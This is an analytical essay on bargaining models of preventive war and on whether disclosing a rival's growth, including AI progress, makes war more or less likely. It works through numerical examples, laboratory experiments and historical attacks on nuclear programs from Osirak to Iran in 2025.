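In all these models, the risk of war depends on whether a state learns of its rival's arms while it can still affect the outcome without fighting. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack works because the leading state has not yet decided whether to arm. Suppose instead that the weapon is certain to arrive unless the lagging state attacks, either because the leading state has made an irreversible investment or because its power comes from economic growth that it will not give up. The threat can then no longer influence the leading state's decision, and the lagging state attacks because it still stands to lose 0.36 by waiting and 0.2 by attacking.

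Concessions would not prevent this war if the winner kept everything from then on, because the shift would meet Powell's condition for an unavoidable war with the same odds, costs and discount factor.

If a state knows before arming that it cannot hide the program, the lagging state's threat to attack can prevent the shift in power. Once the shift is under way and the arming state cannot or will not stop it, the threat comes too late, and clear evidence of what is coming gives the lagging state a reason to attack. The lagging state might have equally good evidence in both situations, and its chance of winning changes by the same amount.

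## When does revealing a rival's trajectory prevent war, and when does it cause one?

A lagging state may learn how strong its rival is today, how fast the rival's power is growing, or what the rival intends to do with that power. Evidence of the rival's present strength usually makes war less likely, because it can correct the overconfidence that leads a state to refuse reasonable offers.

Such evidence also makes a lagging state more patient while power is shifting, because the less it would gain by fighting now, the less it gives up by waiting. In the earlier illustration, the benefits are worth 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.9 and war costs each side 0.1 per period. A state with an even chance of winning would fight to prevent that chance from falling by more than about 0.067. If it learns that its chance is already only 0.3, the threshold rises to about 0.089, so it would no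 longer fight over a coming fall of 0.08. An AI system that already strengthens the leading state may therefore provoke its rival less than the same system would have a year before it was finished.

In practice, strength and growth are hard to reveal separately. A government that shows its rival what its AI can do, and does so again a year later, also shows how fast that AI is improving.

Knowing the leading state's intentions helps only if those intentions will last. Suppose the lagging state's chance of winning is about to fall by 0.12, but it thinks the leading state might never use its added power and might keep conceding 0.4 of the flow. The lagging state will keep the peace if it thinks the chance of such restraint is at least 44%, because its expected loss is then at most 0.067. But a leading state that planned to exploit its lead would also promise restraint, and current leaders cannot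 guarantee what their successors will do.

### A slow or a fast shift

Evidence about a rival's growth can either prevent war or cause it. The following example extends the illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything in the AI competition.

The lagging state's chance of winning is 0.5 today. Next period it will fall by either 0.02 (slow growth) or 0.12 (fast growth) and then stay there. Only the leading state knows which. War today is worth 4 to the lagging state. If it waits, it will receive 0.4 − Δ per period from the next period on, where Δ is the fall, and this is worth 9 × (0.4 − Δ) today. To make peace as good as war, the leading state must offer

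4 − 9(0.4 − Δ) = 0.4 + 9Δ

of today's flow. If growth is slow, this is 0.58. If growth is fast, it is 1.48, which is more than the whole flow, so the lagging state fights.

A lagging state that does not know the growth rate must go by the average. If it puts the chance of fast growth at 0.3, it expects a fall of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.05. An offer of 0.85 is then enough to prevent war, whether growth is slow or fast. Disclosing the growth rate would cause war whenever growth is fast, which is 30% of the time.

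If the chance of fast growth is 0.6, the expected fall is 0.08 and the lagging state would need 1.12. It therefore fights without knowing whether war is necessary. Disclosure would prevent the war in the 40% of cases where growth is slow.

| Chance of fast growth | Expected fall | Offer needed in ignorance | Chance of war in ignorance | Chance of war after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0% | 10% |
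| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.12 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 100% | 90% |

The effect of disclosure reverses where the offer needed to prevent war equals the whole flow. If q is the chance of fast growth, this happens when 0.4 + 9(0.02 + 0.1q) = 1, which gives a q of about 0.47. Disclosure does the most harm just below this point and the most good just above it, so a small change in what the lagging state already believes can determine whether disclosure helps or harms.

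The rival's ignorance keeps the peace in the upper rows because it works like insurance. When the chance of fast growth is 0.3, a slow-growing leading state concedes 0.27 more than it would if its rival knew the truth, while a fast-growing one concedes 0.63 less. The slow-growing state would like to offer less, but a fast-growing state would make the same low offer to pass for a slow one. Disclosure ends this arrangement, just as nobody would sell fire insurance if everyone knew which houses were going to burn.

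States that bargain with each other can do worse on average when more is known, unlike a person who decides alone, who can always ignore new information. When the chance of fast growth is 0.3, disclosure lowers the leading state's average payoff from 6 to 5.4, but when the chance is 0.6, disclosure raises it from 4 to 4.8. The lagging state gets 4 on average in every case, because the leading state makes all the offers and never offers it more than it would get from war.

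The lagging state would still have a reason to spy. If it had an offer of 0.85 and secretly learned that growth was fast, it would gain 0.63 by fighting instead of accepting. It could not easily promise to stay ignorant, even if ignorance were better for the two states together.

The example assumes that the leading state keeps all the savings from peace and cannot control its own growth. If the lagging state could count on receiving those savings later, even the fast shift would not cause a war, and disclosure would be harmless. Disclosure would also keep the peace, whatever the lagging state had believed before, if a fast-growing state could slow down without loss and its rival could confirm the slowdown. Once the rival knew about the fast growth, the leading state would have to choose between a war worth 4 to it and slowing down to keep 6. It would slow down, just as the threat of attack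 deterred visible arming in the earlier cases. If the rival did not know about the fast growth and put its chance at 0.3, the fast-growing state would expect 6.63 and have no reason to slow down.

### Learning from the fighting itself

States also learn about each other by fighting. In models where hidden information is the only cause of war, wars end once each side has learned enough from battle about the other's strength for their expectations to agree. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) combined hidden information with shifting power in one model and found that learning can prolong a war.

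The slow-or-fast example suggests why. A lagging state that puts the chance of fast growth at 0.3 might accept a settlement. If the fighting shows that its rival is improving quickly, and its estimate rises above 0.47, it will accept no settlement. In the model of Wolford and colleagues, a state's war aims grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will become unacceptably strong, and a war can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer it lasts. They also conclude that the patterns expected of a war caused purely by an information problem, or purely by a commitment problem, should appear only when the other problem is absent. Evidence about disclosure from disputes where power is stable could therefore be misleading for disputes where power is shifting.

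### Partial knowledge

Governments can usually choose something between total ignorance and full disclosure, and improving the information can lower the risk of war and then raise it. In the earlier case, the chance of fast growth is 0.6. If the lagging state has a method that detects fast growth half of the time and never gives a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers its estimate of that chance to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. This is just low enough for peace, at an offer of about 0.97. War then happens only when the method detects fast growth, which is 30% of the time. War is certain if the state has no such method, and the probability is 60% if the method is perfect.

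A method that worked less than about 42% of the time would prevent no wars, because finding nothing would not be reassuring enough. Above that level, each improvement would expose more fast-growing states and make war more likely. No government could adjust its intelligence services this precisely, but the example shows that partial knowledge can be safer than either none or complete knowledge.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* for an AI that gives public advice to two opponents. In some games, the AI can help the player it favors by revealing part of what it knows, but not by revealing everything. These games are zero-sum, so one side's loss is the other's gain, whereas war leaves both states with less to divide. The two cases are similar only in that the best amount of information to share can lie between nothing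 and everything.

More accurate intelligence can raise the risk of war even when power is not shifting, as Balsgaard (2016) shows in a chapter of *Arms Races and War* written with Thomas Jensen. In their model, one state receives an intelligence report that may be wrong, then makes an offer without knowing how much war would cost its rival.

Suppose two states with even odds of winning a war dispute a prize worth 1. War would cost the leading state 0.1 and the lagging state 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, each with equal probability. Without intelligence on its rival's cost, the leading state does best to offer 0.4 of the prize, which the rival always accepts. If it has intelligence reports that are right 80% of the time, it offers only 0.35 when a report indicates the middle cost and 0.3 when a report indicates the high one. Some of those reports overstate the cost, and the lagging state then refuses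 the offer and fights. The chance of war therefore rises from zero to 10%, though it would return to zero if the reports were perfect.

The leading state rationally takes a larger risk on each report because its reports deserve more trust. In an earlier model by Reed, more precise information always made war less likely. According to Balsgaard, the results differ because Reed compared situations with the same average estimate, whereas a new report in a given crisis usually changes the estimate.

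It also matters whether both states learn or only one does. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies a state that can spend resources to find out its own strength through secret exercises, weapons tests or proxy conflicts. The state has a reason to run such a test when its rival tries to drive a hard bargain, and bargaining sometimes breaks down as a result. Neither state knows the answer beforehand, so it is the secret test that leaves one better informed than the other. A government that secretly tested what its AI could do in a war would be in a similar position.

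### News that a weapon is almost ready

In the slow-or-fast example, the lagging state learns everything at once. But progress on a new technology usually becomes visible gradually, and the lagging state can wait for more news before it decides. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models a state that already has a new weapon while its rival tries to copy it. The owner is the lagging state here because it will lose its advantage when the copy is ready.

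In this model, both states know that the program exists but not when it will succeed. This fits AI more closely than Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the program itself may be secret. The United States and China each know that the other is developing AI but must guess how far the other has come.

Let λ be the chance that the weapon arrives in the next period, Δ the resulting fall in the lagging state's chance of winning, and C the combined cost of war to the two states per period. Rearranged to match the earlier formula, the condition for war is

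λ(Δ − C) > ((1 − δ)/δ)(1 − p + c).

The right side is the same as before. On the left, the size of the shift is now weighted by its probability. The left side includes C because the lagging state in this model keeps the savings from peace after the shift.

Suppose the weapon would reduce the lagging state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1. With the usual costs and discount factor, the lagging state attacks only if the weapon has more than a one-in-three chance of arriving in the next period. A very large shift in power therefore need not lead to war if it seems far off.

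A lagging state that can't observe this weapon program puts the chance of success at 20% in every period, so it never attacks. If it can follow each step, it waits while success is distant, because it would rather put off the costs of war, and attacks just before the last step, when success is certain. In this model, better surveillance serves the lagging state's interests but turns a peaceful shift in power into a war.

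Bas and Coe conclude that a state developing such a weapon should hide its progress even after everyone knows about the program. Its own statements would not reassure a rival, because it would claim slow progress even if its progress were rapid. Full inspections could prevent an attack if they proved that progress was slow, but they would make one more likely if they proved that it was rapid.

Bas and Coe apply the model to the end of the American nuclear monopoly. In the late 1940s, US intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely test a bomb by 1953, with a small chance of a test in 1951 or 1952. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. They suggest that the United States may have put off a decision about preventive war because it thought it had several more years. They accept that they cannot tell from the model whether this mattered, since the material and moral drawbacks of attacking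 may have been enough to prevent a war.

The risk of war also depends on whether states know what a technology would do. Most inventions hardly change the balance of power, so two states with no idea what the next one will be have little reason to fight over it. Bas and Coe expect more wars when states can confidently estimate the effects of a coming technology. War can then begin before either state has it, partly because each fears that the other will get it first and attack. A convincing demonstration of what AI could do in battle might therefore raise the risk of war even if it revealed nothing about who was ahead.

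### When no news is bad news

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a leading state that chooses whether to invest in its program and a rival that learns about the program's progress only by chance. The program must pass through an early stage and an advanced one. If the two states have no agreement to stop the program, the rival watches and waits until success seems imminent.

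In the case that Bas and Coe analyze, a state attacks at once if it learns that its rival's program has reached the advanced stage. If it learns that the program is still at the early stage, its estimate of the danger falls to zero, and it can start waiting again. If it learns nothing, it becomes more suspicious with every period, because the program has had more time to advance.

For instance, suppose each stage has a 20% chance of completion per period. After one period without news, the lagging state puts the chance that the program has reached the advanced stage at 17%. That estimate rises to 50% after five periods and 67% after ten. If the state attacked after five such periods, half of its attacks would hit programs still at the early stage. Timely proof of slow progress would prevent these attacks.

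The threat of attack does not deter the leading state in this model. It invests whenever it can, because each investment might succeed before its rival finds out. In the earlier result, by contrast, a state would not arm if its rival was certain to see it. A lagging state may therefore be unable to deter the program if it will probably, but not certainly, notice in time.

Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programs, and intelligence estimates of it, explain the outcomes of most confrontations between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker. They also find that better monitoring or efforts to delay a program can encourage proliferation. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* recommends that governments judge such policies by their effect on each potential proliferator, since a measure that discourages one may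 encourage another.

An agreement could stop the program without a war. In later work, Bas and Coe find that states can make such a deal only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. Deals are most likely when the program is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal must be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down an early deal and continue its program. Evidence of rapid progress could therefore lead to negotiation instead of an attack, though it would also strengthen the leading state's bargaining position.

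### Would faster and more visible AI progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, sees the ambiguous period before AGI as the main danger. She therefore thinks faster progress could make the world more stable, provided rivals could observe it. They would see benchmark results, the scale of training and similar indicators, while designs and data could remain secret. Kreps compares the present with 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

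Kreps also thinks governments could use AGI itself to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. Rivals whose simulations gave similar results would then be less likely to misread each other.

This argument holds only if AI improves what rivals know about each other without greatly changing the balance of power between them. Kreps asks states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. If both sides had it, the lagging state would have little reason to fear decline, and the remaining danger would come mostly from poor information. Kreps mentions that a state may strike early for fear of facing a stronger adversary later, but attributes this fear to ambiguity about capabilities and aims. In the models of shifting power, the same fear remains even when both states know everything.

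Faster progress would shorten the period of ambiguity, but if one state gets ahead, it could also combine several steps that the lagging state would tolerate into one that it would fight to prevent. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves room to speed up without a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, writing in the same Perry World House collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Brundage also sees the pace of competition as a danger in itself, because companies and governments cut corners on safety when they hurry.

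In the post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney thinks that common knowledge of AI capabilities would probably reduce the chance of war, but could backfire if a country became more worried as it learned more about its adversary. The worry is that the adversary could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain one. Other countries could no longer enforce any promise it had made beforehand.

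One commenter on the post had looked into the question and put the probability below 10%, mainly because reliably disabling a rival's nuclear forces would be so hard. Another expected other governments to see superintelligence as a commercial product whose military uses emerged slowly.

In the illustration, one of these estimates leads to peace and the other to war. Suppose the leading state will develop superintelligence next period and, with probability d, gain a decisive advantage that leaves its rival with nothing from then on. Otherwise the balance of power stays the same. The lagging state then needs an offer of 0.4 + 3.6d of the flow to keep the peace, and no offer is enough once d exceeds one in six. It would accept 0.76 if d were 10%, but would fight if d were 50%. Evidence that moved a government from the commenter's view to Delaney's could therefore cause a war, and evidence that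 moved it the other way could prevent one.

The result also depends on how destructive the war would be. If fighting reduced the lagging state's payoff by 0.4 per period instead of 0.1, war would be worth only 1 to it. The leading state could offer that much immediately, so the lagging state would not fight even if it were sure its rival would gain a decisive advantage.

Karl Mueller argues in the Perry World House collection that governments will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. The collection's editors add that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could be enough to motivate a preventive attack. This strengthens the case for disclosure when governments overestimate a rival's progress. If they underestimate it, as the United States did with the Soviet bomb, disclosure could increase their fear.

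Disclosure also affects the risk of accidents. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to deploy a powerful technology, each choosing how much speed to give up for safety. An accident would harm both. The states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut back on safety to win if they learn that they are close. Overall, a disaster is less likely when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except in races where a small lead makes victory very likely.

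Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Their model covers accidents but not preventive attacks. Learning that one state is far ahead makes a reckless race, and therefore an accident, less likely. But if the gap is still growing, the same news may give the lagging state a reason to attack.

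### Whether an attack would work

So far in the illustration, a victory by the lagging state has always ended the leading state's growth. Suppose instead that an attack might fail to stop the growth at all. After a failed attack, the lagging state gets 0.4 in the first period and 0.18 in each later one, for a total worth 2.02. The 0.18 is the 0.28 it would have received anyway minus the cost of the war. If the lagging state knows that growth is fast, peace can give it at most 3.52, so it attacks only if the chance of success is above about 76%. Below that, it accepts a generous offer now and a weaker position later, and disclosure does not lead to war.

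The table gives the likely effect of disclosure under different conditions, assuming that war is cheap enough for a lagging state to consider it.

| What the lagging state learns | What it believed before | Can the leading state still stop the shift? | Would an attack work? | Effect on the risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its rival is stronger today than it thought | It overrated its own chance of winning | Either | Either | Usually falls |
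| Growth is slow | Growth was probably fast | No | Yes | Falls |
| Growth is fast | Growth was probably slow | No | Yes | Rises |
| Growth is fast | Growth was probably fast | No | Yes | Stays high, since it would have attacked anyway |
| Growth is fast | Either | Yes, and its rival can check | Yes | Falls or stays low, since the leading state slows down to avoid an attack |
| Growth is fast | Either | No | Probably not | Stays low, but the lagging state must accept worse terms later |

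## Have states attacked after learning that a rival was about to grow stronger?

The models imply that a lagging state will sometimes attack when it learns how fast its rival is growing. This is hard to test against history because it depends on how powerful leaders expected their rivals to become, and most datasets record only the power that states had at the time. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, used a statistical model to forecast future power and estimate each state's chance of winning a later war. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning rose, its rival became more likely to start a war against it.

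The researchers used their own forecasts as a stand-in for what leaders believed. A government may have missed a shift that the model predicts, or known about a secret program that the model leaves out. The result is therefore better evidence about growth that any careful observer could have expected than about sudden discoveries.

Sobek, Foster and Robison found a similar pattern for nuclear programs, where the risk of armed conflict rises as a state gets closer to a bomb. They reason that a program takes years, which gives rivals time and a motive to settle their disputes by force before it succeeds. But the causation could also run the other way, since a government that expects an attack has good reason to want a bomb.

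### Power shifts in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher decides who grows stronger, so the growth cannot be a response to the danger of war. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had 72 students play a version of Fearon's bargaining game for money. In each period, one player proposed a division of a prize worth 1. The other could accept or choose "war", a lottery that cost each player 0.2 and gave the winner the whole prize from then on. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first period and 70% in every later one, and both players knew this from the start.

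After each period, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue, with a 30% chance for half of the students and a 70% chance for the other half. In theory, players in the 30% group should accept any first offer of at least 0.73, because the bad periods may never come, while players in the 70% group should reject every first offer.

Each student played a series of games against 11 others and then a second series. In the first series, students for whom the future was likely to matter rejected opening offers about as often as those for whom it was unlikely to matter. In the second, they rejected 63% of opening offers and the other group rejected 51%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gap was wider for generous offers of at least 0.7, with 61% rejected by the first group and 35% by the second. This supports the earlier point that a power shift is more dangerous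 between states that care more about the future.

The students' behavior still differed greatly from the theory's predictions. In the group where the theory predicted no conflict, about half of the opening offers led to it, partly because the average offer in the second series was only 0.63. In the other group, players accepted more than a third of the offers that the theory predicted they would refuse.

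Everyone in Tingley's experiment knew about the shift, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a player learns of one. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) came closer by varying private information as well as the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict, but when power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. This suggests that removing secrets does little to prevent conflict once both sides expect a large shift, though finding no significant difference is only weak evidence of no effect.

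Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive wars in the laboratory, as long as the rising player's first offer was large enough. The condition matters because the leading state in the earlier illustration, which made all the offers, offered less when war became more costly.

Students who risk a few dollars may not behave like governments, so Quek also examined Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Congress had openly authorized a naval expansion of about 70% in July 1940, and the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941. Japan's leaders could already see that their position would get worse every year, so more information about American shipbuilding would have done little to reassure them. They attacked even though they knew the United States was stronger.

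### Which nuclear programs do states attack?

Nuclear programs are the closest historical parallel to the models of hidden arming. A government chooses to start one, usually in secret, and its rivals often find out before the first bomb is ready. The state seeking the bomb corresponds to the leading state in the models, and the potential attacker to the lagging state, even when the attacker is far stronger, as the United States was than Iraq.

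*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. A plan counted as serious if, for example, a leader authorized force or asked another country to help. Three conditions made an attack or a serious plan more likely: the two states had fought before, the state with the program was highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests diverged.

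The clearest published figure is Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate of the effect of past fighting, which is 2.845 on the scale of their statistical model, with a standard error of 1.006. Another team reproduced both numbers in 2020 from the original data and code. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8.

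These results suggest that a power shift alone is seldom enough to provoke an attack. The United States never considered bombing British nuclear plants in the early 1950s, and Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel left Algeria's nuclear facilities alone, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. The governments that attacked nuclear programs, or considered it, seem mostly to have feared what a particular enemy would do with a bomb. Fearon's argument doesn't require that fear, since a lagging state might fight merely to avoid worse terms later.

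By Fuhrmann's count, states targeted nuclear facilities more than a dozen times between 1941 and about 2010. Most of these attacks happened during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies bombed and sabotaged a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq struck each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two peacetime strikes up to that point, both by Israel. They leave out American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which followed disputes over inspections. Because there were so few peacetime strikes, much of the evidence comes from attacks that governments planned but did not carry out.

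The record of attacks and near-attacks also leaves out the cases that would most favor disclosure. If a government shows that its program is small and its rival stops worrying, nobody plans an attack and historians have no crisis to study, so we can't tell from this record how often that happens.

### Syria and Iraq: a discovery and a deadline

Israel's attack on Syria in 2007 is the best example of new information leading to a strike. Syria was secretly building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) reports that Israel discovered the reactor in 2007. That September, Israel disabled Syria's air defenses with a cyberattack and bombed the reactor before it began operating.

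The United States and Israel had the same information about Syria's reactor, but only Israel attacked. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked President George W. Bush to destroy the reactor. Bush thought the bombing would be easy, but he declined because he expected an attack without warning or a public justification to cause a severe backlash. Israel had fought several wars with Syria and believed that a Syrian nuclear bomb would threaten its existence.

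The Israeli strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 did not follow a comparable discovery. France had sold Iraq the reactor openly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored it, and Israel had proposed to Iran a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear facilities as early as 1977. By 1981, the main change was that the reactor would soon start operating. Israel's government said that bombing it after that could spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad, which would make an attack much harder to justify. This approaching deadline explains the timing better than any news about Iraq's aims.

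Israel also seems to have misunderstood what the reactor was for. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) reports that later evidence confirmed Iraq did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak. Iraq wanted the expertise to run a more suitable reactor if it later obtained one that inspectors did not monitor. It was therefore interested in a bomb but further from one than Israel feared. In the models of gradual progress, a lagging state that learns its rival is further away than it feared can wait instead of attacking immediately.

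The attack then made the danger worse. Braut-Hegghammer finds that it led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons with far more focus and determination, and that Iraq was close to being able to build them when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. Supporters of the strike point out that it destroyed the center of the existing program, and several senior American officials later credited it with ensuring that the United States did not face a nuclear-armed Iraq in 1991.

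### Iraq in 2003: why attack a program that did not exist?

Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* calls the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 a preventive war, aimed at keeping Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. Iraq had repeatedly turned inspectors away and made false statements about its chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active nuclear program, but the United States invaded four months later.

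Little of the evidence about Iraq was new, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the American government was much less willing to accept a small chance that Iraq was arming. Debs and Monteiro explain the war with their model of hidden arming, in which a lagging state may attack without proof that its rival is arming. In their account, the United States was mistaken but acted rationally.

One reason Saddam took this risk is that inspectors might have recorded where Iraq kept its conventional weapons, and its enemies could have used the information. Schram doubts that this fully explains his decision, since Saddam knew from the Gulf War that his army would lose. Schram argues that Saddam was also thinking of 1998, when Iraq turned inspectors away and the United States responded with only four days of bombing. Saddam expected a similar response in 2003 and gambled that the United States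 would not invade.

In Schram's model, a leading state does not know how much it can arm before its rival responds, or whether the rival will respond with a limited strike or a war. If arming 10% more would raise the risk of war by 10%, the leading state might hold back. But if its rival were so good at limited strikes that it would rarely need a war, the leading state might be able to arm 90% more for the same added risk, and it would go ahead. Better tools for limited attack, such as drones and cyberweapons, can therefore make the threat of war less effective.

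David Lake, who replied to Debs and Monteiro on the blog *The Duck of Minerva*, is more skeptical of explanations that assume rational leaders. In earlier work on the war, Lake argued that American and Iraqi leaders both held on to beliefs that the evidence contradicted, and that domestic politics also shaped their decisions.

If Debs and Monteiro are right, inspections thorough enough to rule out a hidden weapons program would have removed the reason for the war. On Schram's account, Saddam would have allowed more inspections if he had thought an invasion was more likely. If Lake is right, better evidence might not have helped, because the people who received it were not prepared to change their minds. The United States invaded after four months of inspections had found no hidden program, which fits Lake's account. But Debs and Monteiro can reply that no inspection at the time could have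 proved that Iraq had nothing to hide.

### China and other programs that nobody attacked

In the early 1960s, the United States learned more and more about China's nuclear program but did not attack it. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, the Kennedy administration discussed options including tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by Taiwanese agents. In 1963, Kennedy's envoy asked Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about cooperating against the program, but Khrushchev was not interested.

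By September 1964, American satellites had photographed the test site, and the American government knew that a test might be close. It said so publicly instead of attacking, and China tested its first bomb in October. Officials thought the drawbacks of an attack were too great. Some had also come to see the danger as smaller. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly alter the balance of power and that China would probably use it cautiously. The Americans knew more about the program than before, but they were less alarmed by it.

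Fuhrmann describes several other governments that considered an attack and held back:

| Date | Possible attacker | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona facility | Egypt made plans, possibly involving Soviet help |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | Nuclear facilities in China | Soviet leaders considered a strike during a border crisis |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa's Y Plant | It detected apparent preparations for a nuclear test and asked the United States to help with an attack, without success |
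| 1982–1987 | India | Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant | Indira Gandhi approved a strike, but India called it off at the last minute |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea's nuclear facilities | The two countries negotiated a temporary settlement |

Discoveries set off crises in South Africa and North Korea, but neither crisis ended in an attack. In North Korea, the IAEA noticed irregularities at the country's nuclear plants. William Perry, then the U.S. secretary of defense, later said the United States had been prepared to risk war to stop the program. The discovery made both an attack and a deal more likely, as in Bas and Coe's later models.

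These cases seem to conflict with Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical finding that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deters states from attacking. Fuhrmann's chapter attributes American restraint toward China and North Korea partly to the military consequences of attacking, and Indian restraint partly to fear of condemnation. The two may be compatible because the dataset includes serious plans as well as attacks. Fear of the consequences may stop a government from carrying out an attack without stopping it from considering one.

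### Iran: more than twenty years between discovery and attack

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran disclosed another, near Qom, in 2009. In their 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps considered an attack on the program less likely than news coverage implied. Iran had spread the program over many sites, might have had others that were still undiscovered, and had enough skilled people to rebuild. Israel and Iran had also never fought a direct war, and such attacks had usually happened between countries that had already fought each other.

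For more than two decades after the discovery of Natanz, Israel and the United States relied on sanctions, diplomacy and sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer worm. An agreement limited Iran's nuclear program from 2015 until the United States withdrew in 2018. On 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, the plant near Qom and a site at Isfahan.

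News about Iran's nuclear program cannot easily explain why Israel attacked when it did, because inspectors had watched Iran's stock of enriched uranium grow for years. In May 2025, the IAEA reported that Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Israel said that Iran was also working on the weapon itself, although American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one.

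A better explanation is that attacking had become easier. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran counted on to retaliate on its behalf, and damaged Iran's air defenses. Israel and Iran also fired on each other directly in April and October of that year. Fuhrmann and Kreps's forecast was wrong, but the condition it depended on had changed, so the case is only weak evidence against their theory.

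The attack also left other governments knowing less about Iran's nuclear program. In July 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left the country and could no longer check where the enriched uranium was. Braut-Hegghammer had warned that strikes could drive a program into secrecy and give the rest of the world a false sense of security. In the models of hidden arming, a lagging state has more reason to attack on suspicion when it can observe less of what its rival is doing.

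### Few sites and little retaliation

Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on a single reactor, so one successful raid could set the whole program back. An attacker facing more sites needs better intelligence as well as more bombs. During the Gulf War, the United States missed some Iraqi nuclear facilities because it did not know they existed or where they were.

Braut-Hegghammer also expects the effect of an attack to depend on how far the program has advanced. A state that has just begun may find rebuilding too expensive, and its foreign suppliers may refuse to help again, as France refused Iraq after 1981. A state that can already produce its own nuclear fuel can recover faster, and the attack may convince its leaders that they need a bomb. A lagging state that waits for conclusive proof may therefore attack when an attack is least likely to help.

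Almost none of the targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Some American officials called for a preventive strike on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders considered one against China in 1969, but neither government went ahead. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona facility in 1991, during the Gulf War, but they landed far from it. There is therefore hardly any evidence of what would happen if a government carried out a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state.

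## Would an AI lead be the kind of power shift that these models describe?

The United States and China lead AI development, and both have nuclear weapons, so either would need an exceptionally strong reason to attack the other over its AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI could be such a reason, assuming that rapid progress toward it continues.

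Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes from a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

- the shift in power that a state expects
- how well different kinds of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable

The first three have close counterparts in the bargaining models. The fourth covers a rival that would make excessive demands once it was stronger, as well as one that would start a war. Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but they think an attempt to keep a monopoly on AGI is more likely to cause one than an attempt to prevent a monopoly.

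### The case for a very large shift

In the earlier illustration, a lagging state fought if it saw more than a one-in-six chance that its rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Some writers on AI think the chance is far higher. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. On this view, a country can keep the military balance if it falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles, but not if it falls behind in superintelligence.

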